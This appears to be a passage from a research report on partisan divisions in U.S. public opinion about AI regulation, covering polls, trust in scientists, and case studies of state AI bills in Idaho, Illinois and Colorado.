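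When polls do ask people to choose, the results depend on how the choice is described. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News they preferred careful development to manage AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Voters could choose the careful option without accepting that the United States would fall behind. Politico made that risk explicit, which probably explains much of the difference.

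*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted in April 2026. Most preferred stricter AI rules even when warned that China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted the rules than didn't.

One possible explanation is that Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. Voters may expect companies to keep developing AI under stricter rules, which makes losing the lead seem less likely. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, found that the threat of China taking the lead could soften support for restrictions. But at that time 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats wanted to limit rapid AI development, so the threat did not necessarily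 divide the parties.

The table lists answers for which the pollsters published figures for both parties. "D" means more Democrats gave the answer, and "R" means more Republicans did.

| Pollster or document | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Limit the building of data centers | 69% | 43% | D +26 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | D +19 |
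| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | D +13 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | D +9 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | D +7 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guarantee an off switch | 88% | 83% | D +5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Control exports of AI | 61% | 72% | R +11 |
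| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | U.S. leadership in AI is important | 34% | 54% | R +20 |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because the pollsters used different samples and methods. The larger differences depend on the subject of the question. Democrats are more supportive of limiting data centers, which are also an environmental issue, while Republicans are more supportive on questions of national strength, and the two parties differ least on safety itself.

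### Are these majorities shallow?

Large majorities in polls on AI safety rules could exaggerate how much people want those rules. Respondents can say yes without paying more for a chatbot or losing a job at an AI company, and few people want to tell an interviewer that they oppose safety. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

The AI Policy Institute's results give this objection some support. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with its three statements about controlling advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on its eight questions about federal oversight, most of which made voters choose between two options. The two sets also covered different policies, so the tendency to agree may explain only part of the difference.

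A forced choice can also favor one side. When the Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, they chose the standards by 78% to 8%. But the description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons, while the other option placed all responsibility on users. A voter with no opinion on AI law could easily have picked the option that sounded less reckless. Voters also preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These results are more informative because both options in each question included some effort at safety.

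When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban the data center. When the alternative was a data center with safeguards, only 38% did. This difference doesn't prove that voters' opinions are shallow. A voter who likes a data center with safeguards best and one without rules least would choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second, without changing her mind. At least 19% of voters may have had that ranking. But politicians can't judge support for a ban from a poll that leaves out the option of safeguards.

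Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer, which tests more directly how firmly people hold their views. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, within the 3.7-point margin of error. Overall support was therefore steady, though people switching in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers on whether they supported new data centers in their area was only 0.55, evidence that many people do not hold firm views on AI policy.

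Republicans do not seem to have simply copied their support for safety from Trump. In the September likely-voter poll, 73% of Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did, so at least 45% put safety first without believing that he agreed. But 30% were unsure which he prioritized, and some of them might change their own answer if they learned that he disagreed.

The polls are better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its strength. Voters in both parties prefer some binding rules to none. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% supported "guardrails", but fewer might accept a particular law and its drawbacks. People who favor a rule also may not base their vote on it, since only 21% of Americans in Navigator's October poll placed AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress.

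### Comparison with other countries

Researchers can reduce the problem of easy agreement by making people choose between regulatory proposals. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

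Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

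People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The 12 points understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and people could not choose between safety and innovation. If *g* is the difference in the remaining 57% of pairs, then:

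0.57 × g = 0.12, so g ≈ 0.21

When the proposals' aims differed, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but well below the 81% who put safety first in Quinnipiac's poll. The proposals' other features sometimes led people to pick the one aimed at innovation, and about 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. If some of them answered at random, that would have moved the result toward an even split. Still, the experiment suggests that a simple question about priorities overstates the preference for safety.

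When asked whether AI requires regulation, Americans averaged 5.40 on a seven-point scale, close to the average of 5.28 across all seven countries surveyed. The average was 5.59 in China and 4.77 in India. Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest preferences for safety over innovation. People in those three countries and China also preferred rules made by government to rules made by technology firms.

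Americans differ more from people in other countries on international rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation, whereas Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive positions. That explanation is consistent with the importance of China in the American polls, but the experiment did not test it.

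Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left–right ideology affected neither general support for AI regulation nor the kinds of proposals people preferred, although they had expected people on the left to favor government rules more strongly. Whether people saw AI as risky mattered much more.

This finding does not rule out a partisan divide in the United States. The researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so a Trump voter with left-wing economic views would count as left-wing. They also combined the seven countries in this analysis, and only 14% of the respondents were American. If left and right differed by 14 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined difference would be about 2 points.

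In a German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment, measured by voting intention, and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. They analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others.

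The German model cannot show that party preference caused these views, because it did not let opinions about AI influence voting intention. It does show that politics can be linked to support for AI rules outside the United States. The two studies may disagree partly because a person's choice of party reflects other things besides economic views, such as which politicians they trust to write the rules.

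## How trust in scientists and other experts came to divide by party

Few voters can check for themselves whether a powerful AI system is safe, so their views on AI law depend partly on which experts they believe. Americans' trust in scientists now divides sharply by party, though it barely did in the 1970s. Some researchers attribute the change to signals from party leaders, some to people's dislike of the remedies scientists propose, and others to scientists taking sides in elections. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

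### The divide since the 1970s

Most of the long-term evidence comes from one question in the General Social Survey, which has surveyed American adults since 1972. Respondents say how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community: "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (Gauchat, 2012) analyzed the answers that 30,802 people gave between 1974 and 2010, comparing those who said "a great deal" with everyone else.

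Over the period, conservatives went from having the most confidence in science to having the least. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% to 35%, according to WGBH's *Study* (2012). Confidence among liberals and moderates hardly changed. The decline among conservatives was gradual but faster among those with college degrees than among those who had only finished high school. That counts against the common idea that people distrust science because they know too little about it.

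At that stage the divide was between ideologies rather than parties. Gauchat found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats over the period as a whole. Conservatives' trust in science also didn't depend on which party held the presidency. Under George W. Bush, a Republican, their trust in Congress, the courts and the executive branch rose, but their trust in scientists did not. By contrast, trust in the government to regulate AI has so far changed with the party in the White House.

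The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their beliefs about risk, objects that Gauchat's result depends on one possible answer to one part of a survey question. A conservative who moved from "a great deal" to "only some" would count as having lost trust, even though only 6.6% of all respondents said "hardly any". Gauchat acknowledged relying on a single question, but he compared it with more detailed questions from 2006 to 2010 and found that conservatives were less favorable to science on those too. The objection is a good reason not to call these conservatives hostile to science, but it doesn't show that their trust didn't decline.

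The gap has since grown much larger, partly because liberals' confidence rose. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) estimates that the probability of reporting a great deal of confidence, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and education, rose from 0.52 to 0.60 among liberals between 2016 and 2022 and fell from 0.37 to 0.30 among conservatives. AP-NORC's *Amidst the pandemic, confidence in the scientific community becomes increasingly polarized* (2022) reports that the gap between the parties also grew, from 9 points in 2018 to 30 in 2021, when 64% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence.

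Some of that jump may have occurred because the General Social Survey replaced most of its face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires in 2021. But the Pew Research Center, which surveyed people online throughout, found a similar shift. In its *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and then held steady. In the latest results, from January 2026, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least that much confidence.

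In *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2025) found that Democrats believed the partisan divide in trust was more than twice its actual size.

The same researchers also challenge the idea that Republicans changed their minds. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of their work, people without college degrees, religious people and rural residents have trusted scientists less than other people have for 50 years, and many of them have moved to the Republican Party. Suppose that 50% of college graduates and 35% of other adults have a great deal of confidence in scientists throughout this period. If graduates go from equal shares of both parties to 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, a gap in confidence of about 2 points (0.15 × 15) opens between the parties. Differences in religion, income and place of residence could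 widen it.

Changes in who belongs to each party probably explain much of the slow drift since the 1970s. But many Republicans must have changed their minds during the pandemic, because a party's membership doesn't change enough in 20 months to explain most of a 22-point drop in its average.

### What people distrust about science

*Polarization of public trust in scientists between 1978 and 2018* warns against confusing distrust of scientists with distrust of scientific research, since a person can believe strongly in the scientific method and doubt that leading scientists follow it. In Gauchat's additional analyses, conservatives were most negative about government funding of science and the use of science to shape policy. He suggests that science lost conservative support partly because, from the 1970s, agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency used it to justify regulating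 business.

In a 2024 Pew survey, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in public policy debates, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). That 32-point gap is wider than the parties' 25-point gap in general confidence in scientists.

The left has also been suspicious of science when scientists seemed to serve institutions it disliked. In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans associated science with the military and its suppliers, and most of the backlash came from the left, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science*. The clear partisan gaps in trust in the 1970s were over large companies, which Republicans trusted more, and labor unions, which Democrats trusted more. *Public opinion trends in American society* finds that the parties now also divide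 over education, medicine, the press and science.

### Taking positions from party leaders

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how people take positions from leaders in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's model, people first have to receive a political message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept it or reject it, and those who follow politics are better at recognizing that a message comes from the other side. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever accepted messages come to mind. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore:

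chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

People with moderate interest in politics are the most open to persuasion by the other party, because they are fairly likely both to hear its messages and to accept them. In a hypothetical example, three Republicans might hear a message from Democratic leaders. The first ignores the news, so she has only a 10% chance of hearing the message, but she knows little that would warn her against it and has an 80% chance of accepting it if she hears it. Her chance of changing her mind is therefore 8%. The second follows the news closely and has a 90% chance of hearing the message but only a 10% chance of accepting it, so her chance is 9%. The third follows the news a little and has a 50% chance of each, so her chance is 25%.

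Zaller's model predicts that when both parties' leaders agree on a position, attentive people in both parties will move toward it, because no leader on their side opposes it. When the leaders split, attentive supporters of each party accept their own side's message and reject the other's, so they move furthest apart. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War, which attentive liberals tended to support while politicians were united behind it and to oppose after politicians divided.

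Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both climate change and evolution, but only their doubts about climate change fit this pattern. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their views of evolution. This would make sense if people learn to doubt climate change from political news and evolution from other sources, such as church.

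A party cue is a signal from a politician or party that shows supporters which side is theirs. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes cues as a shortcut for people who can't judge the science themselves, who may follow them with little regard for accuracy. A cue can also push the other party's supporters the opposite way. For example, a Republican who sees Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, campaigning on climate change may conclude that Republicans should be doubtful.

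In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether such reverse cues turned Republicans against climate science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and each quarter from 2001. They used software to measure how often party leaders' messages on climate change appeared in the news. Skepticism, including among Republicans, changed with party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats.

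Timing alone can't prove that Democratic messages caused the doubt. Democrats may have talked most about climate change when a bill was before Congress, and Republicans may have been reacting to the bill. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment that varied the party cues shown to 3,000 Americans, and the results supported their explanation. But they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample did not represent the whole country. Reading a cue once in a survey also differs from seeing years of news coverage.

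The main rival explanation is that companies and conservative think tanks deliberately spread doubt about climate science. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula see "relatively little evidence" that this campaign reached or influenced the public directly. But it could still have influenced voters indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians whose statements then reached them. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed over the decades.

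### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also resist a scientific claim because they dislike what it would require. Campbell and Kay tested this idea in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime (*Solution Aversion*, 2014). Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, Duke Today, 2014).

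In one experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, and read about a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, compared with 55% when it was a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

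The crime study found the same tendency among liberals. According to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), liberals worried more about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce such violence than after reading that gun control would increase it. Both results are examples of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their loyalties.

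The main weakness of this research is its small samples, which ranged from 120 to 188 participants. Even if half the people in the largest sample were Republicans, and half of those Republicans saw each remedy, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much larger than the experiment found or well under half that size. Campbell and Kay attribute only part of Republicans' skepticism to dislike of the remedies.

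A less irrational explanation is that someone who reads a scientific claim next to a call for a carbon tax may distrust the source, suspecting that the writer wants the tax and has exaggerated the problem. The two explanations lead to similar advice, since either way a warning attached to only one party's favorite remedy will convince fewer people in the other party.

### Scientists who endorse a candidate

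In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment on the effect of learning about this endorsement, conducted with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analyzed the 3,885 who supported Biden or Trump.

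Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by 0.11 on the first measure and did not change significantly on the second. The gap between the two groups in trust that *Nature* was well informed was 0.39 standard deviations among participants who had not read about the endorsement and about 1.35 among those who had.

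People also acted on their distrust. Zhang let participants request articles from any of several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid-19. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with 37% of those who had read about the redesign. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

The effect on trust in scientists generally was much smaller. Trump supporters' trust in scientists' knowledge fell by 0.13 standard deviations and their trust in scientists' impartiality by 0.16, each about a sixth of the existing gap with Biden supporters. This is the least certain of Zhang's results. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found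 weaker evidence that it spread to other scientists. The reanalysis used Zhang's own participants, so a new experiment could still give a different result.

Zhang measured trust minutes after people read the message, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Outside an experiment, many voters would never have heard of the endorsement. The endorsement therefore can't account for much of the 22-point fall that Pew recorded among Republicans, but the experiment shows how an expert body can lose one party's trust.

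One reason for the loss may be that people use an endorsement to guess scientists' politics. In *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, Altenmuller et al. (2024) propose that people trust scientists whose politics they believe match their own. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* reports that the share of conservative Republicans who thought scientists were liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. Zhang's results fit this explanation, because the endorsement did the most damage among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to take sides and so learned the most from it.

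Scientists appear to risk less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. Zhang contrasts his results with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. If so, a scientist could argue for a safety law without losing the trust of the party that opposes it, provided people don't already associate the law with one party.

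Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, studied 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, though the gap varied with the kind of scientist. They also tested short interventions to raise conservatives' trust. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025), these did not work, and Rutjens thinks scientists will have to show people what research does for their own lives.

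### How far this applies to AI

When the first wave of worry about chatbots arrived, the parties had not yet split over AI as they had over climate change. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that 26% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans worried about AI turning against humanity, while Democrats were considerably more worried than Republicans about climate change. Walter and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than other scientists, but that these views were less politicized.

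Party cues on AI are less clear than they were on climate change because AI has prominent critics on both sides. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, have both called for tighter control of AI companies. Hearing Hawley gives Republicans a reason not to see worry about AI as a left-wing cause, as they might if they heard only Sanders. Many Republicans are also unsure whether President Trump puts safety or innovation first. In Zaller's terms, they have not received his message, so Republican opinion could still change if he made his position more prominent.

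Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that some Republicans might turn against AI safety if Democratic leaders made it a major party cause, even if Trump said nothing about it. Pollsters could look for early signs of this by comparing people who follow politics closely with people who don't. If party cues are dividing opinion on AI, the partisan gap should be wider among those who follow politics closely. A gap of the same size in both groups would point to other causes, such as different feelings about business.

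Experts disagree much more visibly about AI than about climate change. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that people could lose control of AI, and LeCun has dismissed that fear. Someone who doubts the dangers of AI can therefore agree with LeCun, while someone who rejects human-caused climate change has to believe nearly all climate scientists are wrong or dishonest.

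AI scientists' open disagreement about risk could protect trust in them as a profession, since neither party has to reject all of them. But it also makes it easy for each party to adopt its own experts. This would probably happen if politicians began to quote only the scientists who suited them, and voters might then treat a scientist's view of AI risk as a sign of party loyalty. Voters also depend more on cues from their party when scientists have no consensus they can rely on.

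Dislike of the remedy should matter less for AI than for climate change if the remedy is a safety rule. Most Republicans support stricter regulation of AI, so they have no reason to deny the danger in order to avoid the rule. But Trump voters are almost evenly split on a pause in development, and some of those opposed may come to doubt the danger because they think a pause would help China. Export controls could have the opposite effect, since more Republicans than Democrats support them. Researchers could test this with Campbell and Kay's method by giving people the same warning about AI with different remedies attached and asking how likely they think the danger is.

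Warnings from AI company executives have no close parallel in the climate debate, where oil companies had reason to play down the problem. People might believe an executive who warns about his own product because the warning seems to go against his interests. They might also suspect him of advertising how powerful the product is, or of wanting rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Business leaders and elected officials already rank lowest among the groups in Pew Research Center's confidence survey, and very few people in either party think the leaders of AI development represent their interests.

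Americans have much more confidence in company research than in company leaders. In 2023 results from the Survey Center on American Life, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had confidence in scientific research by private industry, though Republicans were more skeptical of academic science. If that pattern holds for AI, Republicans might find a safety test more convincing from a company's scientists than from a university. But confidence in AI companies has since fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans, so the parties may no longer agree about company research.

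Independent experts were the most trusted regulators in Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, although more than half of Americans left them out of their three choices. Far fewer people, 21%, chose an international organization, and 17% trusted none of the options. Navigator's published summary does not break these results down by party, so they do not show whether Republicans and Democrats trust independent experts equally.

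The word "independent" probably explains some of the appeal. Respondents could imagine any experts they liked, but someone would have to appoint a real panel, and its members would have known views. If the president appointed them, supporters of the other party might distrust the panel as they now distrust the government's ability to regulate AI. Republicans could also object to the panel's role even if they accepted its findings, since only 35% of them want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. A panel that tested AI systems and published the results, leaving elected officials to decide how to respond, would be closer to the role most Republicans want scientists to have.

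## How AI bills become partisan: evidence from state legislatures and experiments

Voters in both parties can want rules for AI while their representatives divide over a bill. State legislatures are a useful place to study how this happens, because they considered more than 150 AI measures between 2019 and 2022, while Congress did little. Few politicians had told their supporters which side to take by then. One of the resulting laws passed unanimously and another on a party-line vote.

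In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) identify four features of a bill and its debate that can each cause partisan conflict or help avoid it. They surveyed state legislators and followed five AI bills through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

### Four triggers of partisan conflict

A hypothetical bill about software that landlords use to choose tenants shows how the triggers work. Its sponsor could argue that the software discriminates against Black applicants, or that rejected applicants cannot find out why it turned them down. Both complaints might be true of the same software. But the discrimination complaint would draw legislators into a debate over racial justice in which the parties already have firm positions, while the secrecy complaint is newer and not associated with either party. Jacobson and colleagues call the sponsor's choice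 of complaint the problem definition.

The policy tool is what the bill would make people do. A bill might only require landlords to tell applicants about the software, or it might require them to pay for a yearly audit and face fines if they fail it. An audit with fines is more likely to start an argument about the size of government.

Partisan conflict also depends on who testifies. If the only witnesses are landlords' associations and civil rights groups, legislators in each party hear from their usual allies and opponents. It is harder for them to associate a computer scientist who explains how the software works with either side.

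Finally, the sponsor can attach the bill to different policy subsystems, which are existing areas of policy, such as housing, policing or insurance, each with its own regular participants, arguments and preferred solutions. As a housing bill, the proposal would be drawn into old disputes between landlords and tenants that it might avoid as a data privacy bill.

Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favorable policy area "subsystem shopping". Political scientists already used "venue shopping" to mean choosing which institution will decide a matter, such as a court instead of a legislature. In subsystem shopping, the institution can stay the same while the subject of the debate changes. AI touches so many policy areas that sponsors of AI bills have an unusually wide choice, far wider than the sponsor of a bill on teachers' pensions would have.

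### What state legislators thought in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed it. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties, and 96% wanted AI to be carefully managed. The parties differed much more on some other questions.

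| View of state legislators | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | D +6 |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | D +9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | D +29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | D +5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | R +3 |
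| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% | D +12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | D +33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | D +36 |

These answers fit the idea of triggers fairly well. The parties were close on whether AI's risks were serious but far apart on formal regulation, which raises the question of how much government should do. Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted the government to monitor AI companies, and only 8% of Republicans would have left companies to regulate themselves. On particular uses of AI, the widest gaps were over policing and weapons, which had long divided the parties.

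The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties ranked academics second on average, which suggests that both could accept academic witnesses.

The researchers analyzed answers to 12 of the survey's questions using principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many answers to a few underlying dimensions. The main dimension, which explained 54% of the variation, set innovation against ethics and regulation and had little relation to party. Party mattered mainly on a second dimension, which explained 21%. A legislator's general worry about AI therefore did little to predict their party at the time. Only 91 legislators answered all 12 questions.

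The survey's main weakness is its response rate of about 2%. Legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to answer, and they may differ from colleagues who would simply follow their party on an AI bill. Republicans were also overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators. This matters less because the researchers reported the main results separately by party.

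The sample was also small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If they were a random sample and all of them answered, the 29-point gap on formal regulation would have a margin of error of about 17 points:

1.96 × √[ (0.67 × 0.33)/43 + (0.38 × 0.62)/84 ] = 0.175

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The lack of a significant difference on regulating now also doesn't show that the parties agreed, because a real gap of 10 points would usually go undetected in a sample of this size. The answers predate ChatGPT, and many legislators have since had to take public positions on AI.

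### Five bills in three states

Idaho's 2019 bill concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters told a House committee that such software could bring racial bias into release decisions. One representative denied that the software considered race or nationality. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called bias in algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was unfair to people without money.

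The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then put more emphasis on his objection to the software's secrecy, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight it gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The amended bill gave the public access to the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

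The witnesses in Idaho did not divide along the usual political lines, so legislators could not easily tell which side was the liberal one. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, helped write the bill. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software made easier. Defense lawyers, who wanted to reform bail, opposed the bill.

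A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, also told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The example interested those who had opposed the bill, and it moved the debate from criminal justice to the government's use of AI in general. Jacobson and colleagues see this as subsystem shopping. The subject did change during the hearings, but that doesn't establish that the bill's supporters planned it.

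The Illinois legislature took up AI in hiring twice. A 2019 bill required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed with bipartisan support, and representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered in favor. A 2021 amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews. It contained no enforcement provisions, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". Yet a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some opponents said that reporting would burden small businesses.

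Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, which preceded the state's broader 2024 AI law, aimed to stop insurers' algorithms from discriminating against protected groups. It required insurers to test their systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against it.

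A year later, Colorado legislators considered a bill on facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. The bill paused purchases by police and public schools and set up a group to develop further rules. Six academics supported it, and a representative of the state's police chiefs also favored a pause until there were clear rules. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the software. Republicans split, and some who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill voted for this one.

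| Bill | Main argument for it | What it required | Who had to comply | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Racial bias, then secrecy | Public access to documents | Courts and their suppliers | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Employers | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Employers | Some Republicans opposed |
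| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination | Self-testing and reporting | Insurers | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks, including racial bias | Pause on purchases | Police and public schools | Republicans split |

The two Colorado bills make the best comparison because the same state considered them only a year apart. The two Illinois bills share a subject, and the Idaho bill changed during its passage while its sponsor stayed the same. But each comparison involves several changes at once. Colorado's facial recognition bill differed from the insurance bill in how it defined the problem, its tool, its witnesses and its policy area, so the votes can't show which difference won over some Republicans.

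No single trigger explains the results. Racial bias came up in both Colorado debates, but only the insurance bill produced a party-line vote. Strict measures do not always divide the parties either. Colorado's pause on purchases was stricter than the insurance bill's self-testing, yet it won more Republican votes.

A simpler explanation is that Republicans resisted rules that were costly for private business. The two bills that restricted government bodies and their suppliers won Republican support, as did the Illinois notice requirement, which businesses accepted. Opposition appeared when employers had to report data and was strongest when insurers had to test their systems. If this explanation is right, redefining the problem would do little to win Republican votes for a costly rule on AI companies, whereas it could make a large difference if Jacobson and colleagues are right. Five bills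 are too few to decide between the two explanations, and both could be partly true.

Local officials differed by party on more than racial bias. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of checking hiring software for bias, but the gap was nearly as large on regulating AI in general and somewhat smaller on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, so removing the word "bias" from a bill would probably not close the whole partisan gap.

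Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, partly because these left fuller records of testimony and votes. Of 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, most set up commissions, built government expertise or encouraged the technology. Only six regulated AI. The researchers examined five of these, leaving out an Alabama law on facial recognition for which they had too few records.

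Studying only bills that passed probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. Colorado's insurance bill could pass without Republican votes because Democrats controlled the legislature. A similar bill would probably have failed in a state with divided control, and the study would have excluded it, so the cases can't show how often a partisan trigger caused a bill to fail.

Agreement on mild rules can also hide disagreement about what should come next. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to prevent stronger rules. An Illinois Democrat, Representative Flowers, worried that employers could use notice alone to justify using AI without addressing discrimination. The disagreement becomes visible when someone proposes the next step, as happened in Illinois in 2021.

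### Could politicians exploit divisions over jobs?

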